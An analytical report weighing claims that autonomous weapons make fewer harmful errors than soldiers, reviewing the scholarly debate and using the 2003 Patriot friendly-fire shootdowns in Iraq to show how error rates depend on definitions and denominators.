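# Do automated weapons make fewer harmful errors than people? The military record and the evidence such claims need

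## The claim and what a fair comparison needs

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Armed forces have long used such weapons for defence, for instance to shoot down incoming missiles that arrive too fast for a gunner to react. The current dispute is mostly about using them to attack. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of civil society groups that began in 2013, wants a treaty against weapons that lack meaningful human control. Some governments, companies and scholars respond that machines would kill fewer civilians and friendly troops by mistake than soldiers do, so a ban would lead to more deaths. This claim depends on comparing the error rates of machines and soldiers, which is harder than it sounds.

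This report distinguishes automation from autonomy. Automation covers any function that a machine performs in place of a person, such as steering a missile, following an aircraft on radar or sorting hours of drone video. Autonomy is a narrower term, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin defines in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013) as the ability to pick out and attack a target without further human intervention once someone has assigned the task. He adds that roboticists do not mean free will by it. An air-to-air missile that homes in on the aircraft a pilot chose is automated. The Phalanx, a naval gun that can search for, evaluate and fire at threats by itself, is autonomous, and Arkin puts the Patriot air-defence missile, which killed allied aircrew in Iraq in 2003, in the same group. Decision-support systems fall between the two, because the software finds,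 ranks or recommends targets but a person formally approves the attack.

### The case for the machine

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin gave six reasons why robots might one day behave better than soldiers. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when the identification is doubtful. Its sensors may come to pick up more than human eyes do. Designers can leave out fear and anger. A robot need not fall into "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin thinks this helped cause the US warship Vincennes to shoot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot can also combine more information than a soldier can, and do it faster. Finally, a robot working beside soldiers could record and report their abuses. The list doesn't include fatigue. *The question of autonomous systems is not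 why but how* (Arkin, 2020) mentions that robots can fight without sleep, but as a military attraction rather than a reason to expect fewer mistakes.

The point about self-preservation is probably the strongest of the six, since it holds even if machines never see or reason better than people. A soldier at a checkpoint who waits to be sure about an approaching car may be killed. But the benefit comes from having nobody in the line of fire, and a remote-controlled robot provides it too. The argument therefore supports taking soldiers out of danger, but only partly supports letting machines choose targets.

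For evidence of how soldiers behave, Arkin relies heavily on a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the Surgeon General's Office. About 10 percent of soldiers and marines reported mistreating noncombatants, which the survey defined as hitting or kicking someone, or damaging property, without need. Seventeen percent agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents, and 45 percent of soldiers and 60 percent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. These figures measure misconduct and attitudes, not how often a soldier mistakes a farmer for a fighter. A machine that never took revenge could still make that mistake more often than a soldier does.

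Arkin does not claim that such robots exist yet. He has supported a moratorium since 2013, and in 2020 he wrote that the technology should be accepted only if it causes fewer noncombatant casualties than soldiers do. He wants states to ban it if it cannot reduce those casualties.

Governments have taken up the argument as well. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper for the United Nations talks on these weapons, lists five ways in which autonomy could reduce harm to civilians:

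- munitions that disarm or destroy themselves
- software that makes commanders more aware of civilians
- better forecasts of what a strike will do
- automated identification, tracking, selection and engagement of targets
- machines that reduce the need for troops to fire at once in self-defence

Only automated identification and engagement replaces the person who picks the target with a machine. The other items help a person choose, make the choice less urgent, or make the munition safer afterwards. Even most of the examples of automated identification and engagement are weapons that more accurately hit targets people had already identified. In the most famous example, a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which had survived hundreds of American sorties over seven years.

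Kevin Jon Heller, who teaches international law in Copenhagen, makes the fullest version of the argument in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). In his reading, applying the law of war depends mostly on recognising visible things such as a uniform or a gesture of surrender. This largely means classifying objects, which machines are getting better at. People judge badly under pressure. One study he cites gave trained naval officers six 18-minute simulations in which they had to decide how threatening incoming aircraft were. The officers ignored how reliable their sources were and gave more weight to information that supported their conclusions, and experience made almost no difference. Training does little to remove such biases. By contrast, the people who program and activate a weapon can think slowly, before the battle starts. Heller therefore expects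 machines eventually to comply with the law better than soldiers, but grants that they may not do so now and that nothing guarantees they ever will.

Heller (2025) has since restated the claim with explicit conditions in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. He holds that using an autonomous weapon in a particular combat situation is permissible only if it can comply with the law there at least as well as human soldiers. He thinks that might happen soon in the air and at sea, and perhaps never in dense cities. The state that wants to use the weapon has to show that it meets this condition. These conditions make the claim hard to fault as a principle, at least for anyone who judges weapons by their results. They also mean that the claim can be made only for a given weapon, task and place.

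### What the critics answer

Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic (2025) argue in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* that Heller's comparison is unfair because it sets real soldiers, with all the biases psychologists have catalogued, against an ideal machine. They think he should compare soldiers with autonomous violence as it actually happens. They point out that his evidence for machine vision included one company's figure of 94.78 percent accuracy, which Heller himself describes as a result for photos of consumer goods, and another company's promotional video for a product that scans for concealed weapons in shopping malls and hotels. They expect thin or unsuitable training data to produce brittle systems. They also worry about speed, citing a Bloomberg report on Project Maven, a US military targeting program, that describes people signing off on as many as 80 targets in an hour.

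Heller replies that nearly all of this applies to soldiers too. Soldiers are biased, and no exercise can prepare them for every situation. Training cannot reproduce the fear of death, which greatly affects soldiers but does not affect machines. He says complaints about data and testing matter only if those problems are worse for machines than for people. Schwarz and Renic had called his confidence in the technology an article of faith, and he says the same of their optimism about humans.

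Each side's criticism of the other's evidence seems right. Heller's evidence about people comes from laboratory psychology and statistics on how accurately soldiers shoot, and his evidence about machines comes from product claims. None of this shows how many real attacks were wrong. Schwarz and Renic don't have that figure either, and their warning that autonomous weapons could make war more brutal is as much a forecast as Heller's claim. The legal scholar Marta Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, asks how anyone can compare machine and human targeting errors without statistics on the human ones. Heller concedes that her concern is legitimate but thinks the psychological studies partly address it.

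Some opponents don't think a count of errors can settle whether automated weapons are acceptable. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote that a machine cannot do justice to the gravity of a decision to use force, "even if it may be more accurate than humans". Schwarz and Renic deny that technical effectiveness is the only standard for judging warfare, because killing has moral meaning only for humans and a machine cannot understand that meaning. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) accepts that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings is stronger than critics have admitted, but still finds such targeting unethical because it fails to respect the humanity of the enemy. Heller objects that such views would forbid a weapon even where it spared civilians, though he admits that he cannot refute them.

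In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) defend the use of such weapons without adding up harms across people, because just war theory, as they read it, does not treat right and wrong as a sum. The error rate matters most to those who base their case on it, such as Arkin, Heller and the United States. It also matters to some opponents. According to Heller, even Heyns accepted that there could be an obligation to use robots if they complied with the law better than the human alternatives.

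### Three claims that people run together

"Machines make fewer mistakes" can mean at least three things:

- a machine alone errs less often than a person alone
- a person with a machine errs less often than a person alone
- introducing the machine lowers total harm

Heller and his critics mostly argue about the machine alone. Comparing a machine with a soldier fits cases where a weapon directly replaces a soldier, such as Heller's example of Ukrainian drones that lock on to a target and fly themselves the rest of the way. Bo objects that such cases are not the norm. Many states treat teams of people and machines as their default way of bringing artificial intelligence into the armed forces, so human and machine errors are increasingly hard to separate. Arkin (2015) himself recommends using the weapons alongside soldiers, never as a replacement, with an override for a human operator. His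 comparison of robot and soldier therefore does not describe the arrangement he favours.

A better machine does not automatically make a better team, because people may accept its output without checking it against other information (automation bias) or distrust it when it is right (undertrust). According to studies that Heller cites, operators question a machine less as it proves more reliable, so the errors that remain are the ones they are least likely to catch. Arkin uses the case of the Vincennes, which shot down an airliner, as an example of a human weakness that robots could avoid. Heller uses it as an example of undertrust, because the crew ignored the ship's Aegis combat system when it correctly indicated that the airliner was climbing. On Heller's account, a test of the machine by itself would not have predicted the shootdown.

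Whether total harm falls depends on something else again, which is how often people use the weapon once they have it.

### What counts as an error

In this comparison, a harmful error is a use of force against someone or something that would not have been a target if the facts had been known, or a failure to stop an attack that then kills people the system was meant to defend. There are several kinds of harmful error, and a weapon can make fewer of one kind but more of another.

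Misidentification is an attack on a person or object in the false belief that it is a military target. Collateral damage is harm to civilians from an attack on a correctly identified target. The American working paper similarly distinguishes commanders who mistake civilians for combatants from commanders who do not know that civilians are near a military objective. In the second case, the harm counts as an error if knowing about the civilians would have stopped the attack. If the commander foresaw the deaths and accepted them, the harm is not an error. Friendly fire is a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces. It often begins with a misidentification, but a badly aimed shell can also cause it.

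Evidence on precision shows how accurately a weapon hits what it is aimed at, which is separate from whether the target was identified correctly. A laser-guided bomb reduces collateral damage because it lands where somebody pointed it, but if they pointed it at the wrong house, it will hit that house just as accurately. Heller correctly answers Bo that avoiding civilian harm also requires hitting the combatant one aims at. But he also cites estimates from Afghanistan that misidentification caused half or more of civilian casualties, and better aim would not prevent those.

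An error of omission is a failure to fire when firing would have saved people, as when an air-defence battery lets a real missile through. Bo writes that missing real targets is arguably as serious as attacking false ones, and that developers must train and test for both. A system that fires more readily will stop more attacks but also kill more friendly forces, and one that never fires will never attack a false target. If an error rate counts only one kind of error, the system's owner can therefore make it as low as they like by allowing more of the other kind.

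Official definitions leave room for this problem. The United States' *Human Machine Interaction in the Development Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) repeats the Pentagon's definition of an "unintended engagement", which requires damage to persons or objects that human operators did not intend to attack. Suppose software wrongly marks a car as hostile and an operator approves the strike. Read literally, the definition might not cover this mistake, because the operator intended to attack the car, but it might cover the same strike by a weapon acting alone.

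Breaking the law also differs from making a mistake. Heller's standard is legal compliance, and the United States notes that civilian casualties do not necessarily reflect a violation. An honest misidentification can kill a family without being a war crime. A machine could match soldiers on compliance and do worse on harmful errors, or the reverse, so evidence about one is not enough to establish the other.

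### Errors divided by exposure

Once the errors have a definition, the comparison is a pair of fractions:

error rate = harmful errors ÷ exposure

An error rate is the number of harmful errors divided by exposure, the number of opportunities for error. Exposure can be counted in engagements (decisions to fire on one target), sorties, radar tracks or strikes. The claim that a machine errs less means that its error rate is lower than the human baseline, the measured error rate of people doing the same task under the same conditions. A list of incidents gives only the number of errors. If soldiers carried out ten wrongful strikes and a machine carried out one, we can't tell which had the lower error rate without knowing how many strikes each carried out in total.

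For the two fractions to be comparable, at least five conditions have to hold.

- Both sides need the same definition of error. If analysts count only friendly fire for the machine but every civilian death for soldiers, they have not compared anything.
- Both need the same unit of exposure. An air-defence crew that watches 10,000 radar tracks and fires at 20 of them, 2 wrongly, has an error rate of 1 in 5,000 per track and 1 in 10 per engagement. Both figures are correct, and quoting the first for the machine and the second for people would make the machine look 500 times better for no reason at all.
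- The task has to be the same. Arkin speaks of outperforming soldiers "under comparable circumstances", and Heller wants the comparison made for specific combat situations. Shooting down rockets over an empty sea and searching houses are different jobs, whoever does them.
- Someone has to look equally hard for the harm on both sides. If investigators find four in five of one side's errors and one in five of the other's, a side that truly errs half as often will appear to err twice as often.
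- There must be no confounding, meaning no other difference between the two groups that could explain the difference in their results.

The last condition is the most likely to fail in practice. Arkin recommends confining autonomous weapons to narrow missions, such as guarding the perimeter of a demilitarised zone, and to high-intensity wars between states, where they are less likely to meet civilians. This is a sensible precaution, but it would bias the comparison. Soldiers would still handle the crowded streets and ambiguous cases, so the machines' record would look better even if they identified people no more accurately. The bias can also work against machines, if commanders send them where the danger or confusion is greatest.

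Heller asks that a fair comparison consider the limits of both humans and machines, and these conditions do that. They allow the comparison to include soldiers' fatigue and fear, provided that it also includes the machine's faults, the gaps in its training data and the people who operate it.

### More precise weapons and more strikes

Even a fair comparison of error rates doesn't show whether fewer people will die. The American paper assumes fewer will, partly because forces can fire fewer weapons for the same military advantage if each is more accurate. That reasoning held for the Thanh Hoa bridge, a single target that no longer needed bombing once it fell, but it may not hold where the list of targets can grow.

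In an invented example, an air force carries out 100 strikes a month and hits the wrong target in 10 percent of them. Each wrong strike kills three civilians. New software then cuts the share of wrong strikes to 4 percent. It also finds targets much faster, so the air force now carries out 500 strikes a month.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes in a month | 100 | 500 |
| Share on the wrong target | 10% | 4% |
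| Wrong strikes | 10 | 20 |
| Civilians killed in wrong strikes | 30 | 60 |

The error rate has fallen by more than half, but the deaths have doubled. The number of errors falls only if the number of strikes grows by a smaller factor than the error rate shrinks. Here the error rate shrank by a factor of 2.5, so 250 strikes a month would have produced the original ten wrong ones. The table also omits collateral damage from strikes that hit the right target, and the number of those strikes has risen from 90 to 480.

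An advocate could fairly answer that 390 more successful strikes might shorten the war or prevent attacks that would have killed more than 30 people, but a lower error rate is not evidence that they would. Automation can also reduce the number of hurried engagements, which may make civilians safer even if nobody's judgement has improved. When a robot scouts ahead or a defensive gun shoots down incoming mortar rounds, for example, troops have less need to shoot back at once.

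Heller sees a larger version of the same problem. If autonomous weapons spare both soldiers and foreign civilians, he writes, democratic publics may tolerate more wars. He considers this the most persuasive objection to such weapons, but replies that it applies just as well to most of the weapons states developed over the past century.

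## Patriot friendly fire in Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the three airmen aboard. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the aircraft. British and American investigators have published enough about these incidents to calculate an error rate for the Patriot. The rate ranges from nearly one in five to less than one in a million, depending on what counts as an opportunity for error.

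### How a Patriot battery fires

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station with a small crew, and up to eight launchers. The radar searches the sky, and a computer in the control station tracks each object and lists it as friendly, hostile or unknown. If it lists an object as hostile, the computer can send a launch command. According to the U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of a field manual, the radar then picks up the missile in flight, the computer steers it towards the target, and a seeker on the missile finds the target in the final part of the flight. Each battery reports to a battalion command post, where an officer called the tactical director oversees several batteries and exchanges information with other forces.

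The battery has to establish what an object is and whose it is. Classification sorts objects by type, such as aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The software does this largely from how the object flies. Identification separates friends from enemies, mostly through identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the battery sends a coded radio challenge and a friendly aircraft's transponder sends back a coded reply. A correct reply shows that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because the transponder on a friendly aircraft may be broken.

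Classification mattered even more than usual in Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, noted that Patriot's job there was to stop ballistic missiles. Batteries could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles but had no assigned role against aircraft. Under those orders, a battery would fire at a jet only if a person or a machine had first misclassified it as a missile.

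The Patriot's mode determines how much the crew decides. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who first worked on the system in the late 1970s, explains that in semi-automatic mode the computer supports the decision but fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can still abort a missile in flight, but Hawley describes automatic mode as mostly all-or-nothing, with few points at which a crew can influence the computer. The Patriot is therefore an autonomous weapon in Arkin's sense when it is in automatic mode, and closer to a decision-support system in semi-automatic mode.

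When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army advised against using its automatic mode. Engineers had adapted the mode's logic from Safeguard, a short-lived system for shooting down nuclear missiles, where the danger of hitting a friendly aircraft hardly mattered. The Army dropped this guidance once it began using Patriot against ballistic missiles. Hawley thinks this was because those engagements are too fast and complex for a person to take part in each step.

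Bertuccelli's *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (2004), written while he was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives a rough timeline of 50 to 100 seconds for an engagement: about 20 seconds to detect a launch, 10 to 60 for the crew to check the track, and 20 to choose a launcher and load the missile with data. The crew's check varies most in length, and automatic mode can skip it.

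### The Tornado, 22 March

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports the Royal Air Force inquiry's findings. Ground crew had checked the jet's transponder before the engines started and found it working. On the way home, the aircrew confirmed that the switches were in the right position. Shortly before three in the morning local time, the pilot began descending towards the base from just under 18,000 feet.

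A Patriot crew nearby was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The aircraft's descent matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and a symbol on the crew's display showed one coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF challenge and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide and fired in what they believed was self-defence. Their missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly. According to FlightGlobal, the battery fired from 25 kilometres away and had successfully engaged a ballistic missile the day before.

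The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had failed, most likely because it lost power. There is no firm evidence that the jet answered any identification challenge during the mission. Some power failures didn't trigger a cockpit warning, so the crew would have had no way of knowing. A British missile unit that regularly checked the transponders of departing aircraft had not reported a fault either.

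The inquiry thought a working transponder would have saved the aircraft. Several other things might have saved it too. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery didn't have the codes for it. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery could reach its battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. It also criticised the classification criteria for covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

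Several of these safeguards depended on the same transponder. The Patriot software treated the lack of an IFF reply as one sign that an object was a hostile missile. A single fault on the Tornado therefore made the jet look more like a missile and also removed the main evidence that it was friendly. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), a master's thesis on the accident, similarly concludes that the battery, without a data link or the simpler codes, had only one source of identification left, which failed.

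The inquiry listed "autonomous Patriot battery operation" as a contributing factor. The term refers to the battery working without a direct connection to its headquarters, not to how the target was chosen. The Ministry of Defence did not name the firing mode, but wrote that the crew launched the missile. Bertuccelli had reported a belief that both shootdowns happened in automatic mode, but he gave his presentation the day before the British findings came out. The official account therefore seems more reliable, and according to it, the crew had time to refuse the shot but fired. US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

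### The F-16, 24 March

Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. A Central Command spokesman told Fox News that the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at the source of the signal and damaged the battery's radar. Nobody was hurt. The Defense Science Board wrote that the battery had been mistaken for an enemy missile site.

The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reported that the battery was preparing to fire and that the pilot averted disaster by firing first. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told the newspaper that the pilot had done the right thing. Coyle may well be right, but the pilot still attacked friendly troops believing they were the enemy, so in a count of harmful errors this one counts as a human one. For Patriot it was at most a near miss, and a rate that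 counts only shootdowns omits it, even though it might have been a third shootdown.

### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a human check before Patriot fired. According to Hawley, they had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but it couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready. In practice, the order to ready a launcher became the decision to fire, even though it didn't sound like an order to fire.

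On 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying south after bombing Baghdad. Patriot batteries had moved up to the Karbala Gap, southwest of the city, to protect American troops from a feared chemical attack. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, describes what happened next. An E-3, the Air Force's flying radar station, tracked the jets and reported them as friendly. The Patriot system also tracked them, but labelled them as unknown and did not match its tracks to the E-3's. It then classified the lead jet as a ballistic missile heading for the area the battery was defending. Without checking the track, the operator ordered the firing units to switch to operate mode, and a few seconds later the system engaged the target automatically. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

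Hawley gives almost the same account of the order. The tactical director at the battalion told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only for them to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which the director either didn't know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired.

Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), gives a different account. In it, one battery mistook the jet for a missile and told the command post, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also reported a missile. The reports seemed to confirm each other, everyone involved became more confident, and the command post ordered the launch of two missiles.

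These accounts disagree about whether anyone decided to fire. Hawley's and CNA's are probably more reliable on this point, because Hawley led the Army's study of the human side of the shootdowns and the CNA analyst Larry Lewis had briefed the Defense Science Board on Patriot's performance in the war. The accounts can also be reconciled, because Hawley says the order to ready the launchers amounted to an order to engage, and someone summarising the investigation could easily have recorded it as one.

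Sources also disagree about what the radar had detected. CNA says that the system misclassified a real aircraft. Hawley wrote in 2017 that there was no object behind the track, only electromagnetic interference between radars. In this account, the missile flew to where the computer had sent it, switched on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile there and homed in on the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby. The Army's own history of the war gives this some support, since it listed interference as a possible contributor to the loss of a US fighter, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*. But Hawley had earlier described the jet as misclassified, and the Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to determine exact causes.

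How to prevent such an error depends on which of these happened. If the software misread a real jet, a better match with the E-3's track could have corrected the mistake. If the track was false, no transponder could have answered the battery's challenge, because no aircraft was there to carry one.

### Missing signals and missing links

The Defense Science Board's task force met from August 2003 to June 2004 and examined the whole air-defence system as well as the batteries involved. It found that encrypted IFF (identification friend or foe) had "performed very poorly" across the war. The Army and Air Force had already seen the problem in many training exercises, and the task force's members wrote that they were still puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

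The task force was just as critical of the data links. It found that the communication links and the ability to match tracks from different sensors were "simply not there", although planners tended to assume that Patriot, the E-3 and the Navy's Aegis ships routinely shared sensor data and matched their tracks. A battery's closest connection was to its own battalion, and even that was sometimes weak. *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an information paper from the U.S. Army's air-defence school, adds that nobody had emphasised connecting Patriot to the joint data network in Kuwait, and that crews at Patriot sites in different countries did not tell each other about the anomalies they were seeing.

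For the F/A-18, the failure to match tracks probably mattered more than any missing signal, because an American aircrew had already identified the jet correctly. For the Tornado, the first failure was the broken transponder, and weak communication links then removed the chance to make up for it. Both errors happened partly because Patriot lacked information that others on its own side had. Testing only its radar and software would not have revealed this problem.

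The task force also thought that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than a sky full of friendly aircraft, and recommended giving operators more control. The Army later restricted the automatic mode. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes a later Army manual under which crews may engage aircraft only in manual mode, while they typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. This rule is sensible, but it would not by itself have saved either jet in 2003, because the computer had classified one as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile.

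### Two shootdowns and three error rates

American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war, as Hawley reported in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). Nine destroyed ballistic missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18 percent per engagement. The general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre found that rate unacceptable and asked for the study that Hawley led.

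Eleven engagements are very few, so the true rate could be far from 18 percent. The exact 95 percent interval runs from about 2 percent to 52 percent. If the true rate were 2.3 percent, two or more errors in 11 engagements would occur only one time in 40, and if it were 52 percent, two or fewer would be equally unlikely. The calculation also assumes that every engagement was equally likely to go wrong, which is doubtful because one error began with a transponder that was not working and the other perhaps with radar interference.

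The 18 percent also calls for caution because the count ended with an error, at least partly as a result of that error. After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriots from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence, and none fired again during the invasion. A common correction for a series that stops at a mistake is to leave out the last event. With so few engagements, this lowers the estimate from 18 percent to 10 percent. But according to Hawley, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the defended areas, so the count might have ended there anyway.

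The Defense Science Board used much larger numbers. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, and the coalition deployed about 60 Patriot fire units. The Board concluded that Patriots had "millions" of possible occasions to observe a friendly aircraft. It did not show its calculation, but if every flight had passed every fire unit, there would have been 41,000 × 60, or about 2.5 million, occasions. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists 54 batteries instead, which gives about 2.2 million.

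| Exposure | Errors ÷ exposure | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements by American Patriots | 2 ÷ 11 | 18%, or 1 in 5.5 |
| Coalition flights | 2 ÷ 41,000 | 0.005%, or 1 in 20,500 |
| Possible observations of friendly aircraft | 2 ÷ 2.5 million | 0.00008%, or about 1 in 1.2 million |

The highest rate is more than 200,000 times the lowest, and the errors are the same two shootdowns throughout.

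The rate per engagement measures how often Patriot was wrong when it fired, so it is the natural figure for someone deciding whether to trust a launch. But it depends heavily on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Iraq had sent 90 ballistic missiles at the defended areas instead of 9, and Patriot had hit them all, the same two friendly-fire shootdowns would have given a rate of 2 in 92, or about 2 percent, without any improvement in the radar, software or crews.

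The rate per flight is closer to what a pilot would want to know before taking off. But many of the 41,000 flights presumably never came within range of a Patriot, so pilots who flew home past several batteries every night ran a higher risk than 1 in 20,500.

The rate per observation comes closest to measuring how well the system distinguishes friendly aircraft from missiles, but its denominator is the least reliable of the three. Patriot batteries served in eight countries, and no aircraft flew past all of them, so 2.5 million observations is closer to an upper limit than a count. A single aircraft in view of a battery for ten minutes could count as one observation or as hundreds. A proper comparison needs the number of friendly aircraft that Patriot radars tracked and the computers classified. Neither the Board's summary nor the Army's statements include that number.

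### The nine missiles

Advocates of automation can fairly cite Patriot's record against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot engaged all nine that threatened the areas it was defending, and counted eight engagements as certain successes and the ninth as a probable one. None of the missiles caused damage or loss of life among coalition forces. Commanders feared chemical warheads, so even one missile getting through could have been a disaster.

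These interceptions belong in the comparison because letting a real missile through is also a harmful error. Bertuccelli estimated that wrongly shooting down an aircraft would kill fewer than ten people, while failing to stop a missile could kill thousands. These are rough guesses from a student presentation, but the imbalance is real and explains why the Army accepted a weapon that fires readily.

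Nine successes are a small sample and call for the same caution as the 18 percent figure. Even if all nine were certain, the exact 95 percent interval for the success rate would run from 66 percent to 100 percent.

The total also leaves out many missiles. The Arms Control Association found in the Army's history of the war that Iraq fired at least 23 ballistic and cruise missiles and that Patriots did not engage 14 of them. Four were out of range and one exploded soon after launch. The Army gave no official explanation for the other nine, though it implied that at least three were heading somewhere harmless. Patriots stopped none of the cruise missiles. The Army dismissed several cruise missile attacks as ineffective because they caused no casualties. These attacks do not count as harmful errors, but the lack of casualties owed more to where the missiles landed than to the defence.

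The Army stated that Patriot "undoubtedly saved many lives". It probably saved some, but nobody knows how many, because that depends on where the nine intercepted missiles would have landed and what they were carrying, so we can't weigh the deaths of the three airmen against a known number of lives saved. The interceptions show that Patriot can be worth having despite its mistakes, but not that a crew with more control over the launch would have done worse.

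### The 17 percent figure

CNA reports that friendly fire caused 19 of the 109 American casualties in the major combat operations of 2003, or 17 percent. This figure and Patriot's 18 percent measure different things, so their similarity doesn't show that people and machines were almost equally dangerous to their own side.

Patriot's 18 percent is a share of engagements, while the 17 percent is a share of casualties. An attack that kills ten people counts once in the first figure and ten times in the second, and an attack that hits nobody counts only in the first. On 23 March, at Nasiriyah, an A-10 attack aircraft made at least eight attacks on a company of Marines after ground forces had wrongly told the pilots that no friendly troops were north of a bridge. American fire killed at least ten Marines there. If all ten are among the 19, one misunderstanding accounts for more than half of the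 human figure.

The 17 percent also depends on the enemy's performance. Of the 109 casualties, 90 had other causes. If that number had doubled and friendly fire had still caused 19, the share would have fallen below 10 percent, even though American troops would have made as many mistakes.

The figure includes friendly fire of every kind, including incidents involving automated weapons, and CNA gives the Patriot shootdown of the F/A-18 as one of its three examples. Lieutenant White is therefore presumably one of the 19. The total covers only Americans, so it excludes the two British airmen in the Tornado, but their aircraft counts towards Patriot's 18 percent.

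The two records are hard to compare in the same unit. Patriot's friendly fire accounts for 1 in 109 American casualties, or less than 1 percent. That low share hardly counts in its favour, because a handful of batteries fired 11 times while a whole army was fighting its way to Baghdad. Calculating a human rate per engagement would require the number of times American pilots, gunners and infantry opened fire, which CNA does not give. CNA uses the 17 percent figure to make the more modest argument that a human decision to fire does not guarantee a good outcome, and the figure is good evidence for that.

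### What crews deciding by hand would have done

The proper human baseline for Patriot would be the error rate of crews who made each firing decision themselves, with the same radar and the same poor links, in the same airspace. The war produced no such group. The Defense Science Board described the operating protocol in general as largely automatic. Even if some batteries had stayed in semi-automatic mode throughout, commanders would probably have chosen the ones that faced the fewest missiles, and that difference in threat would have confounded the comparison. After 2 April, Patriot made no errors under the Air Force's tighter control, but it also made no engagements, so no error rate can be calculated for that period.

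It is unclear whether a crew deciding by hand would have done better. They would have seen the same missile symbol, produced by the same software, and the same lack of an IFF reply. The Tornado case suggests that this might have been enough to persuade them to fire, since the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and still fired. With the F/A-18, a requirement to authorise the launch would have given someone another chance to look at the track. But by Central Command's account, the people at two batteries and the command post already believed it was a missile.

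However, delay alone would probably have saved the Tornado, so a procedure that forced the Patriot crew to wait might have worked even if their judgement was no better than the computer's.

Waiting is risky when the target is a real missile. Crews had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage Iraq's short-range FROG-7, according to the Army's history. On Bertuccelli's timeline, a crew that took the full minute to check a track would need 100 seconds. Crews working by hand might have spared one or both jets but let a missile through, or they might have made the same mistakes as in 2003 and also fired too late at missiles.

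More recent wars have added to the count of errors but have not yet provided the denominator needed to calculate an error rate. In December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg mistook two returning Navy jets for anti-ship missiles, shot one down and narrowly missed the other, according to Task & Purpose's report on the Navy's investigation. In 2026 three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait. Early reports, which Air Data News summarised while the investigation was still open, suggested that the pilot of a Kuwaiti fighter was responsible.

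General John Rafferty, who heads the US Army's missile-defence command, said in August 2026 that army units had successfully engaged 125 ballistic missiles in the 12-day war between Iran and Israel, according to TWZ. That is about 14 times as many as Patriot stopped in Iraq in 2003. With that many engagements, researchers could estimate Patriot's error rate considerably more precisely, but they would also need to know how many engagements failed or were mistaken, how many friendly aircraft the batteries tracked, and which mode each crew was using when it fired.

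## Crew, machine or both: whose error was it?

When a computer proposes a target and a person approves it, a wrongful attack takes two mistakes, the computer's in proposing the target and the person's in accepting it. Anyone who counts human and machine errors separately has to assign that attack to one of them, and the choice can decide which appears to make fewer errors. Counting every such attack as a human error leaves the software with no errors, however many wrong targets it proposes, and counting them all against the software does the same for an operator who approves everything.

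Testing the computer and the operator separately doesn't solve the problem, because the number of wrong attacks is a product:

wrong attacks = wrong proposals × share of them that the operator approves

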